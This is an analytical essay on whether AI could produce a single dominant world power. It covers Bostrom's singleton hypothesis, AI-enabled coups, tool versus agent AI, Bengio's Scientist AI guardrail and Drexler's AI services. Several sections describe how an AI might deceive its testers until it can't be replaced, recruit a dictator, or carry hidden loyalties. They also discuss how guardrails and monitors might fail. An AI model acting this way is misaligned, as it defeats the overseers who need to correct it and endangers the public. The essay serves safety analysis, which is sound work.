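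A country could also become dominant by outgrowing the rest. Suppose it starts with a quarter of world output and everyone else's economy grows by 3% a year. It would reach 90% of world output in about 50 years if it grew by 10% a year, and in about 14 if it grew by 30%. Other countries would therefore have decades to respond to ordinary differences in growth, but they might not have that long if the leader's economy were run largely by AI. Trade would slow the divergence if the leader had to buy chips or minerals from its rivals. As in Sytsma's simulations, followers would do best by acting while the gap was small.

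Mergers would reduce the number of competitors more quickly. Companies might combine to share the cost of data centres, or because the weaker ones could no longer keep up. Competition authorities can block such deals. A merger also wouldn't immediately create a large technical lead. If Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had merged in March 2026, Alibaba's best model would have been only 54 points behind the merged company's best in the public vote. But the merged company would have controlled far more computing power than any of the four had alone.

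If the United States took control of the AI companies on its territory, it would combine all the developers at the frontier and have an average lead of about seven months over China. Close competition between American companies is therefore almost no evidence against a dominant American state. But its rivals would still have nuclear weapons and might try to sabotage its AI programme, so it would need a much larger lead to dominate the world.

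Governments could also create a single dominant power by treaty. They would have to give a common authority the power to enforce its rules and accept that they couldn't leave at will, because a single dominant power must be able to stop its own members from challenging it. An agreement that only limited AI development would not be enough. A treaty without such enforcement powers can fail just when it is needed. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons.

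### Bostrom's argument from history

Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He considered this "more likely true than not". His broader reason for expecting one power was that human political units have grown over time, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, with regional alliances and international institutions added more recently. If this trend continues, it ends with a single unit.

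The last century fits the trend badly. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up. The British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land around 1920, while today's largest country, Russia, covers little more than a tenth. International institutions have grown, but the United Nations can't tax anyone, and any of five countries can veto Security Council action. The European Union has gone further in combining states' powers, but Britain left it in 2020.

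The forces behind the earlier growth may not apply to the final step, either. States often combined against an outside enemy, and a world government would have none. Bostrom suggested that a catastrophe could unite states instead, since the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. But governments kept control of their armies after both wars, which were the most destructive of the twentieth century.

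New technology could make a single dominant power more or less likely. Bostrom thought better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to establish, while cryptography might make it harder to establish one that relied on strong central control.

A better argument for his hypothesis doesn't depend on the trend. He suggested that a singleton, once formed, might be able to prevent any internal challenge for ever. If so, even a small yearly chance of one forming adds up. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. This makes a singleton fairly likely in the long run without making it likely in the next few decades. But the yearly chance might not stay constant. Independent settlements in space, for example, could make it much harder for any one power to control everyone.

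## What would make a single dominant power dangerous, and what could it do well?

A single dominant power could solve some problems that are almost impossible for separate powers to solve, but nobody outside could correct it if it went wrong. Bostrom thought that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral". In his view, they would all be able to solve global *coordination problems*, in which everyone would be better off if all sides held back but each side gains by going ahead.

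### What separate powers find hard

Arms races are the most familiar of these problems, and they are expensive even if no war follows. Suppose two rival states are deciding whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds it, each gets a benefit of 3. If both build it, each gets 1, because they have spent the money and are no safer. If only one builds it, that state gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up with 1 instead of 3. A singleton could impose a penalty of 2 for building. If the other state held back, a state would then get 2 by building and 3 by holding back. If the other state built, it would get −1 by building and 0 by holding back. Each would do better by holding back in both cases, so neither would build.

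The two states could sign a treaty instead. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes two obstacles that would remain even if their leaders were perfectly rational. The first is that nobody can hold a sovereign state to its promises in the way that national governments enforce contracts between companies. The second is that states can't always share the information that a deal depends on. For example, to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, the United States might have to reveal information that would make them easier to destroy.

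A race to settle space could be wasteful in a similar way. Bostrom cited a model by Hanson which predicts that, without a singleton, competing settlers would burn up the resources of space in the rush to claim them. Assadi adds that settlers who used resources for anything except making more settlers might gradually lose out. Suppose one group puts everything into expansion and grows by 10% per generation, while another that starts at the same size puts a little into art and comfort and grows by 9%. After 1,000 generations, the first group would be about 9,000 times as large as the second.

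Bostrom also wanted to avoid extreme inequality, such as one state or a small elite using a decisive technological lead to take most of the world's resources. This is an odd argument for a singleton, because that state or elite might well become one, but he argued that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more equally. If ten evenly matched countries each had a one-in-ten chance of winning everything, they might all prefer a guaranteed tenth. A country that already expects to win has much less reason to accept that deal, so the countries would have to agree early.

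His broadest concern was that evolution through competition favours whatever spreads, which may not be what anyone wants. Assadi's example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming. Almost nobody would have chosen this outcome, and no group could have prevented it alone. A singleton could change what competition rewards, for example by banning a practice that gives its users an advantage but makes life worse for everyone in the long run.

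### Other ways to escape competition

Assadi names two solutions other than a singleton: strong cooperation between independent groups, and a defensive advantage so great that each group can ignore its competitors.

In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey were at risk of overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. States have managed something similar by limiting CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But a secret weapons programme is much harder to spot than a boat in the wrong place. Assadi suggests that technology might help, through reliable lie detectors or mathematical methods that let a state prove one fact without revealing others.

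Strong defences can protect one group's dominance as well as many groups' independence. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an essay about the long-term effects of advanced AI, considers a future in which people have settled other star systems and attackers can hardly ever capture one. Whoever received each system at the start could then hold it indefinitely. Thousands of groups would be safe from conquest if the systems had been divided among them, but a single group that had received nearly all of them would be just as secure in its dominance.

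Assadi uses the three solutions to estimate the minimum chance that competition rather than choice will shape the future. Suppose world government has a 50% chance, strong cooperation has a 50% chance without one, and a strong defensive advantage has a 50% chance without either. The chance of getting none of them is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. This is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The calculation is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that a singleton is the best solution. Assadi leaves open how bad an unchosen future would be and warns that trying to prevent one could increase other risks.

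### One failure for everyone

The main risk of creating a singleton, according to Bostrom, is that it turns out to be a bad one. States can turn bad too, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". Imagine ten states of equal size, each with an independent 10% chance of falling under a terrible regime. On average, a tenth of humanity would live under such regimes. The average would be the same if one world state had a 10% chance of turning terrible. But the chance of everyone living under a terrible regime would be one in ten with the world state and only one in ten billion with separate states. (Real states influence one another, so the true difference would be smaller.)

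Separate states can also recover, often because of outsiders. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979. Millions of people escaped from East Germany. China's leaders began to open its economy in 1978, partly because they saw how much richer some neighbours had become. Under a bad singleton there would be no foreign army to invade, no other country to escape to, and no other, more successful society to copy.

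A bad singleton might also lead to *lock-in*, a situation that the people living under it can no longer change. Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi points out that AGI systems need not age or die, and that people could copy them, protect their records against errors and reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. Treatments that stopped ageing could similarly keep a human ruler in office. Bostrom thought mind control might also help a singleton suppress challengers.

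It is still hard to show that a regime would last literally forever. With a constant 0.1% chance of collapse each year, a regime would have about an even chance of lasting 700 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be less than one in a million. Assadi notes that even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time for which Earth will support life. The difference between a long-lived regime and a permanent one matters for predictions about the distant future, but a tyranny that lasted 700 years would still harm about thirty generations.

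Trying to create a singleton could itself start a war, especially if one country used force while its opponents were still strong. Assadi imagines a nuclear power that suddenly becomes the only country able to block all incoming missiles. It might then be able to conquer the world with its own weapons. Rivals who saw this coming would have a reason to attack before the shield was ready. The leading country could promise not to abuse its position, but no one could make it keep that promise once it was too strong to challenge. Bostrom added that trying to prevent a singleton can also have drawbacks and risks.

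### When a misaligned AI rules

Engineers usually make a new technology reliable by learning how it fails and fixing the faults. This doesn't work on an AI that can stop anyone from switching it off or retraining it. If such an AI has the wrong goals when it gains control, it will keep them. This is why many people who expect a ruling AI say alignment must succeed on the first attempt.

Testing the AI beforehand may not show whether its goals are good. An AI with bad goals has a good reason to behave well while its developers can still replace it, and it may behave differently once they can't. Developers might therefore see the same good behaviour in tests from a well-aligned AI and from a misaligned one that was waiting for an opportunity.

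The argument applies only to the last step, though, and developers get plenty of practice before it. They learned to make language models follow instructions through years of trial and error on models that had no chance of taking control. How much this helps depends on how closely the AI that gains control resembles the ones before it. Much of the experience should carry over if that AI is the product of years of gradual improvement, but much less will if it appears within weeks of a major redesign. The argument also assumes that nothing else is strong enough to contain the AI if it fails. "One attempt" therefore reasonably describes a sudden takeover but is too pessimistic for a slow one.

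A misaligned AI might also rise to power with a human partner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that, until capable robots are common, a rogue AI would depend on people for energy and hardware. It might persuade a dictator to help by offering technological or political advantages. According to the paper, autocracies are more likely to take unwarranted risks and make mistakes that help such an AI, because they lack some of the checks on a democratic government. The AI might also need to persuade only one person, rather than the many it would usually have to persuade in a democracy.

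### When a few people rule through obedient AI

Even a dictator needs other people's help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways soldiers and police limit a government. They can refuse particular orders, and if the government treats them or their families badly enough, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. In August 1991, for instance, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and a coup by Communist hardliners collapsed within days.

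AI could remove this limit by doing the work of the people who might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI developer could build a hidden loyalty into models that the government and the army later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade on a scale that nobody else could match.

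*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives an example of such exclusive access, in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers receive unrestricted use of the company's next AI system. Without proper oversight, they begin to use it to gain power. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might talk. If a plot involves 500 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, it has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. With five people, the chance is about 95%.

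A dictator could use the same technology to stay in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns of a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots that would suppress uprisings. AI could also make protest less effective by helping the authorities predict unrest and break it up before it grew. A ruler with an automated army might no longer fear a mutiny, but a successful cyberattack could give the attacker control of the weapons.

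How soon this could happen depends on how far governments automate their armed forces. As long as people do most of the fighting and policing, an executive with highly capable software would have to persuade, deceive or blackmail many of them, and some would probably refuse. Refusal becomes less likely each time a government replaces one of these people with a machine that follows orders.

Aligning an AI more closely with its operators' intentions makes it less likely to seize power for itself, but can increase the danger that they use it to seize power, because it would help if they told it to. Developers could train it to refuse such orders, which would restore some of the discretion that human soldiers have, but anyone able to retrain the AI could remove the refusal. Preventing all retraining would avoid this, but would also make it impossible to correct the AI's goals if they turned out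 to be wrong.

The two dangers can also combine. People who use AI to take power have to trust it with tasks they would once have given to other people, and can't easily ask those people to check its work. If the AI is less obedient than they think, they may be handing power to it.

### Who would enforce the limits?

The inhabitants of a singleton might control it by vote, as Bostrom suggested. But elections work partly because soldiers and officials might not help a government that lost and refused to leave. In a world with one automated army, whether the losing government left would depend on whose orders the army followed.

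A constitution could require a legislature and a court to approve any use of the army. If those bodies had forces able to defeat the executive's, the world would contain more than one power, so it would no longer strictly be a singleton. If they didn't, the rule would hold only while the army's AI respected it. A well-designed AI might refuse an unlawful order more reliably than any general, but democratic control would then depend on its designers getting it right on their only attempt, before it took command.

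They would also have to decide how easily voters could change the rules. The American constitution protected slavery, and an amendment needed the approval of three-quarters of the states. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states allowed slavery, more than enough to block abolition, and only a civil war ended the deadlock. An AI that enforced a similar constitution perfectly could lock in its worst parts. If the rules were easy to change, however, a temporary majority could make its own power permanent.

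Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has expressed a related hope for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the apparent triumph of liberal democracy at the end of the Cold War. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) reads this as a claim that AGI would give democracy a permanent advantage. It objects that Amodei spends several pages on how fragile democracy is, then treats the right technology as enough to make democracy last for ever. A permanent advantage over foreign autocracies also wouldn't guarantee that the leading democracies stayed democratic.

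Another proposal is a singleton that does very little, like Bostrom's almost undetectable machine. He warned against assuming that it would be rigid or eager to expand its powers, as large human bureaucracies often are. But it would need enough power to detect and stop any possible rival, so only its own goals would keep it from interfering in everything else. If it decided that a political movement threatened security, nobody could overrule it.

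A minimal enforcer would also provide only some of the benefits, because solving more of Bostrom's four problems would require broader powers. It could prevent an arms race by banning certain weapons and inspecting the places where people might build them. But preventing extreme inequality might require it to tax and redistribute wealth, and controlling evolution might require it to decide who could make copies of themselves.

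A good singleton might preserve different societies within its territory. People could then move between societies and copy the ones that did well, which would restore some of the benefits of a divided world. China did something like this in 1980, when the central government let Shenzhen try out market policies that later spread to much of the country. This diversity can correct honest mistakes if the ruler wants to learn from them. But a hostile ruler could end the experiment at any time, and a region strong enough to prevent that would be an independent power.

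## Can powerful AI be kept as a tool that only advises?

Developers can build powerful AI that only gives advice, but they will struggle to stop people from turning it into an agent that acts. Good advice is often worth carrying out automatically, and the code to do so can be short. An AI limited to advice couldn't seize power by its own actions, which would remove one of the main dangers of a ruling AI. But by 2026 the leading AI companies were selling agents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a detailed plan for powerful AI without goals, and one of the main uses of that AI would be to check what agents do.

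### Tools, oracles and agents

A tool and an agent can do the same calculation, but only the agent acts on it. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in practically all modern software, so they could build AGI that only reported its results. People could use such a tool to examine the goals they planned to give an agent before building the agent.

An *oracle* is a goal-directed system that people confine to answering questions. In one version Karnofsky had in mind, the AI has goals that conflict with people's, and its developers have trapped it in a sealed computer. In the other, they have given it the goal of answering helpfully, which may be as hard as giving an agent good goals. His tool would have no goals to contain or get right. Google Maps, for example, has no goal that misleading a driver would serve.

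This distinction is less clear than it sounds. A participant in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, an online discussion of Bostrom's views, pointed out that Google Maps could be said to have one very modest goal, which is to make the pixels on the screen show the shortest route. A more useful test may be whether a system chooses its output for the effect it will have on the world. By that test, a route planner that shows the fastest road is a tool, but one that picks whichever route will get the driver to stop at a sponsor's petrol station isn't, even though both only draw lines on a screen.

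### Yudkowsky's reply

In a discussion of AI risk with Tallinn, Karnofsky sketched a program that would go through every possible action, predict the outcome, score it and report the best one (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a safe program, and that no real planner can check every action. For the Rubik's Cube, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. An AI that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. Its recommendations would then depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted.

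Users might also be unable to check the answer. If someone had asked the chess computer Deep Blue to justify a move, the full explanation would have been a tree of billions of possible continuations of the game. An AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, and nobody could tell by reading it whether the protein would fold as predicted. This objection is weaker when people can test the answer safely. A laboratory could make the protein and try it on cells first, but a government can't try out a war plan on a small scale.

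Asking for clear explanations creates another problem, because the developer has to decide how to score them. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. An AI scored on good outcomes instead of accurate explanations might tell the patient something false that led to a better result. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, but he concluded that building a safe adviser would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

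These failures happen because the AI chooses its words for their effect on the reader, which makes it an oracle in Karnofsky's terms. But a tool that summarises a complicated plan must leave things out, possibly including the drawback that matters most to the user. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether developers can build a system that explains complicated plans without learning to steer its readers.

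### People are the slow step

The writer Gwern predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools in the market. Most people want results, such as arriving at a destination, and good advice is only a step towards them. People are also slow. By *Amdahl's law*, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can become. If a person takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed.

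Requiring human approval for every step can make software repair much slower. Suppose an AI reads the error reports, changes some code, runs the tests and tries again, taking 40 steps of 30 seconds each. If a programmer takes two minutes to approve each step, the repair takes five times as long. The table also shows what happens if the AI becomes ten times as fast.

| Human check | Time with the original AI | Time with an AI ten times as fast |
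|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Ten-minute review of the finished repair | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Two-minute approval of every step | 100 minutes | 82 minutes |

If a programmer must approve every step, the much faster AI saves only 18 minutes out of 100. Twenty repairs a day would require 800 approvals and nearly 27 hours of a programmer's time. The company would have to hire more reviewers or accept less careful checks. Something similar may already be happening at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

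Reviewing only the finished repair takes much less effort and can still stop a bad change from reaching customers. It can't prevent damage while the AI is working, such as the deletion of a database. The company can reduce that risk by giving the AI an isolated copy of the program, but some faults appear only in the live system.

Human checks can also make the result worse, so they are worth keeping only while the person catches more errors than they introduce. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. Grandmasters once chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch mistakes. Later, players let the computer suggest moves and picked among them. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

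Agents are valuable because they act quickly, but their speed also makes their mistakes expensive. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Gwern notes that a high-speed trading firm could not stay profitable if many people had to approve its trades, which makes such failures hard to stop. The economic case for agents is weaker in slower fields. A new drug spends years in trials, so a month spent reviewing an AI's suggestions beforehand adds little to the total time.

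### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose their own data, computation and experiments. This advantage would matter even if people were fast enough to approve every action.

An AI can learn with far less work if it chooses its own data. Suppose it needs to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about a degree. If the test temperatures are random, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If it picks them itself, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time. Ten tests are then enough, because halving the range ten times divides it by 1,024. Most real problems don't divide so neatly, but choosing data also helps an image classifier that has been trained on 99 dogs and one cat and can select more cats.

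An AI can also use its computing power better by spending longer on the hard parts of a problem. Experiments matter most when success is rare. A recording of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the recording would have nothing to imitate. An agent could instead try a movement, improve on its best attempt and eventually succeed. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

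Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can choose to only answer questions. This may be true of the best possible systems, given enough data. But the proof doesn't show that the agents companies build will be better advisers, and it doesn't address safety.

Many of the actions in Gwern's argument also take place inside the computer. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, a DeepMind employee placed its stones on the board. A system can therefore learn by acting in a simulation and then only recommend moves. Such a system isn't necessarily a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since AlphaGo, for example, was rewarded in training for winning. But people can still get many of the benefits of active learning without letting the AI act in the outside world. They would lose most in fields such as robotics, where good simulations are harder to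 build.

### How the 2012 prediction has fared

Karnofsky thought tools should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", since practically all the software he knew of worked that way. Yudkowsky disputed this at the time, pointing out that computers rearrange their memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without the user's permission.

For about a decade, Karnofsky's picture fitted the most general AI systems fairly well. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it could write essays and computer code, but it only answered users' prompts. This was evidence against the expectation that such general ability would require an agent.

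In 2025 and 2026, more AI systems began to act on their own instead of only advising. The original 2021 version of GitHub's Copilot suggested code for a programmer to accept or ignore, whereas Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both released in 2025, could edit files and run tests themselves. Casper and colleagues reported a sharp rise in deployed agents, which suggests a broader change. In research, Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that goes from an idea to a finished paper on its own. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, so this is better evidence of autonomy than of scientific quality.

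The prediction was wrong about what companies would build, but Karnofsky's technical point has held up better. The same language model can run a chatbot or an agent, depending on the software around it and the permissions people give it, and many people still use AI only to get answers.

But a system that can't act may still have goals. Language models learn from text written by people, who have goals, and may imitate those goals in their answers. Gwern thought the danger of a tool learning to plan like an agent was mostly theoretical until seeing how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

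### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and 12 co-authors proposed *Scientist AI*, which would try to explain what people write instead of imitating them. They divide agency into intelligence, the pursuit of goals, and the ability to affect the world, and argue that most of the danger of losing control arises only when an AI has all three. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it would output only probabilities.

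It has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. An *inference machine* then uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The probability of a theory depends on how simple it is and how well it predicts the data:

**P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)**

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the vertical bar means "given". A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than its rival starts with a probability 1,024 times lower. To become as probable as its rival, it must make the observed data 1,024 times more probable than the rival does.

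To answer a question, the system takes an average over all the theories, weighted by their probabilities:

**P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)**

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well. One predicts that an action is harmless, and the other predicts a 40% chance of serious harm. Scientist AI would report 20%. A system trained in the ordinary way might arbitrarily end up with the first theory and confidently report no danger.

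No computer could list every theory, so the inference machine would be a neural network that learns to approximate the average. Its developers could train it on examples generated by the world model. Go shows why this might work. The rules fit on a page, but playing well requires a large network, and AlphaGo could generate as many practice games from the rules as it needed. Bengio and his co-authors argue that the estimates would approach the correct probabilities as computing power increased, but this doesn't guarantee accurate estimates with any finite amount of computing power. As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields.

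The system would also have to separate facts from claims. If an engineer writes that a bridge is safe, Scientist AI would consider possible explanations for the statement, such as that the bridge is safe or that someone paid the engineer to say so. It could then estimate the probability that the bridge is safe, whereas an ordinary language model mainly learns what an engineer would be likely to write.

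Several features should keep it from developing goals. Its training depends on a fixed set of data, so it gains nothing by changing the world. It keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to pursue a long-term plan. A theory with a hidden agenda would also need extra bits to describe, and each extra bit halves the theory's starting probability. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that they need to do more research on hidden agendas. The penalty for length applies to the theories, but a goal might arise in the neural network that approximates them.

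### Checking an agent's actions

As a *guardrail*, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the figure was too high. In the software-repair example, it might check all 40 steps in seconds, which would remove most of the delay from human approval. It would have to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might find a harmful plan that the guardrail didn't recognise.

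The guardrail could also allow for uncertainty in its risk estimates. If it estimates a 0.5% risk but the true risk could be as high as 2%, and the limit is 1%, a cautious guardrail would block the action.

Choosing the limit is difficult because agents take so many actions. An agent that takes 10,000 independent actions, each with a 0.01% chance of harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. But a very strict limit would stop more harmless work. A guardrail that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless steps would interrupt about a third of 40-step repairs. One that wrongly blocked 0.1% would interrupt about 4%, and companies would be much more likely to leave it switched on.

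### What LawZero has built and tested

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). The research plan published that year had a quick route, adapting an existing language model into a guardrail, and a slow one, training a Scientist AI from scratch. Training from scratch should avoid the habits that ordinary models pick up from imitating people and seeking their approval.

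LawZero's main result since then is a formal argument that such a system would be safe, published by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument depends on *consequence invariance*, meaning that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. A chatbot that gets approval by flattering people will learn to flatter them, but a system trained with consequence invariance gets no such feedback.

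The paper argues that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, even though its training penalised inaccurate probabilities. Random errors would almost never be coordinated in this way. A hidden goal could coordinate them, so the argument depends on training not encouraging the system to develop one.

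LawZero acknowledges that the argument rests on assumptions. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor, although LawZero is now researching such agents. In the announcement, LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions but reports no results.

The design has become more specific. LawZero describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that evaluates them, so the system can be creative without relying on every idea it produces. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes a model built on demonstrably true or false statements, such as "humans breathe oxygen" or "the earth is flat".

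LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Its researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, either by switching some off or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed, and the models often answered with perfect accuracy. After seeing labelled examples, the models could also learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

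This matters because developers have used the first kind in training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use. A model might therefore be able to tell whether it is in training, and might behave well only then. The experiments are useful evidence about a risk in ordinary models, but they don't show whether Scientist AI would work.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Even an AI that only makes predictions can affect the world. Suppose an AI forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a 5% probability, customers stay calm and the true probability is 5%. If it publishes 90%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the true probability becomes 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the AI should give. An AI with the goal of making accurate forecasts over many years might even choose answers that made the world more predictable.

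*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This removes the AI's choice between self-fulfilling answers. A second copy of the AI could judge whether publishing the forecast would be harmful. However, the forecast leaves out how people would react to it, which a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to warn the public.

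The imagined situation also has to be consistent with the information the AI has. If the AI gives the situation zero probability, calculating the answer means dividing zero by zero. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, and a hidden goal could determine which one the AI gave.

A system without goals can still do harm through its advice. Gwern mentions complaints in Los Angeles and elsewhere that navigation apps make traffic worse by giving each driver the route that looks best for them. Scientist AI could help people predict such effects, but only if someone thought to ask about them.

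### From adviser to agent

A good planner is easy to turn into an agent. A programmer can ask it what to do next to achieve a goal, carry out its answer automatically, report the result and ask again. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described this as routine. Once a program answered a question reliably, the administrator would let it act with as little human input as possible.

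Bengio and his co-authors recognise this danger in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and propose using another copy of Scientist AI to refuse dangerous requests. This could work while the provider controls access, but someone who stole the model or downloaded its open weights could run it without the guardrail. The paper accepts that technical measures won't be enough and also calls for laws and international treaties.

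People could also misuse the advice without building an agent. Bostrom warned that an oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage even if it worked as intended. A small group planning a coup, for example, might be willing to carry out the steps it recommended themselves.

Competition makes it harder to limit AI to advice. Gwern expects some people to choose agents whatever everyone else does, and to outcompete those who rely on tools. A guardrail would partly address this problem, because companies could use one without giving up agents. But they would have to pay for it and accept some false alarms, and a company that refused might gain an advantage unless governments or customers insisted on guardrails. Limiting agents to bounded tasks, as Drexler proposed for AI services, could reduce the danger while keeping much of the benefit of automation. AI that only advises will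 probably last longest in fields such as medicine, where testing is slow anyway, and is least likely to last in trading, cyberattacks and war, where a few seconds' delay can be decisive.

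## How would a world of AI services work?

In a world of AI services, people would get most of what they want from advanced AI by requesting particular tasks, and AI systems would do much of the work of creating new kinds of service. Drexler described this world in 2019, both as a forecast and as advice on developing AI safely. He was largely right about how people would use AI, but he didn't foresee that one general model would provide so many of the services. He also left open who would own the services, which matters more now that a few companies decide who may use the most capable models.

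### Research that produces more services

Drexler's argument starts with automating AI research. If AI can eventually do any task that people do, it can do the tasks that make up AI research, and it would take them over gradually. By 2017, researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs and training methods, although people still had to choose which possibilities the programs searched.

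Each automated task is a service, and some services help to build others. Suppose a company needs 12 weeks to develop a translation service: four to prepare the data, four to find a good design, two to train the model and two for people to test it. The company then builds one AI service that prepares data in a week and another that finds a design in a week, so its next translation service takes six weeks. It can also use these two services to develop their replacements, which would make later projects faster still.

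This improvement is recursive, because better AI helps to produce better AI, but no single system has to rewrite itself. One program proposes a design, another trains the new model, and the company tests the result and releases it as fixed software. Drexler points out that a brilliant engineer who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve problems, so even in people, doing a job can be separated from learning to do it. AI developers routinely separate the two. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars can send its records to one development centre, which learns from millions of miles of driving a day and sends back an upgrade.

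No fixed list of services could cover every task, but a customer with a new task could order a new service for it. The system that made services would have to interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, build and test a solution, and monitor it in use. Drexler argues that a collection of services able to do this would be generally intelligent as a whole, however limited each service was.

Drexler did not think this would prevent an intelligence explosion. He considered automated research the most direct route to one, and thought accelerating progress could concentrate AI abilities in a few places. In the translation example, human testing means a new service takes at least two weeks, however fast the other steps become. He wanted to keep strong human guidance for products that act in the world, but thought basic research on algorithms could safely run with much less. The gains Anthropic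 reported in 2026 look more like his account than like a machine rewriting itself, since engineers were using existing versions of Claude to write code faster.

### Why a bounded task gives little reason to seek power

Many people expect advanced AI to seek power because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. Drexler accepts this argument for goals with no limit in time or scope. But the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in his summary of Drexler's report, defines a service as something that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time.

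The time limit on a task can determine whether extra resources are worth acquiring. Suppose buying an extra server lowers a system's score by 5 points, but the server then adds 1 point a day by improving the system's work. If the task lasts one day, the system has a net loss of 4 points. If the goal is open-ended, the system breaks even after five days and gains from then on. Greater intelligence wouldn't make the server worth buying for the one-day task. Drexler supports this with Bostrom's own *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If that is true, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one page cheaply and well.

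The protection weakens when tasks last longer. By the same calculation, the server would bring a net gain of 360 points over a year. A spending limit could stop the system from buying it, but the system would still benefit by persuading someone to raise the limit. Tasks that take minutes are therefore much safer in this respect than tasks that take months, but customers have good reasons to want AI that can do the long ones.

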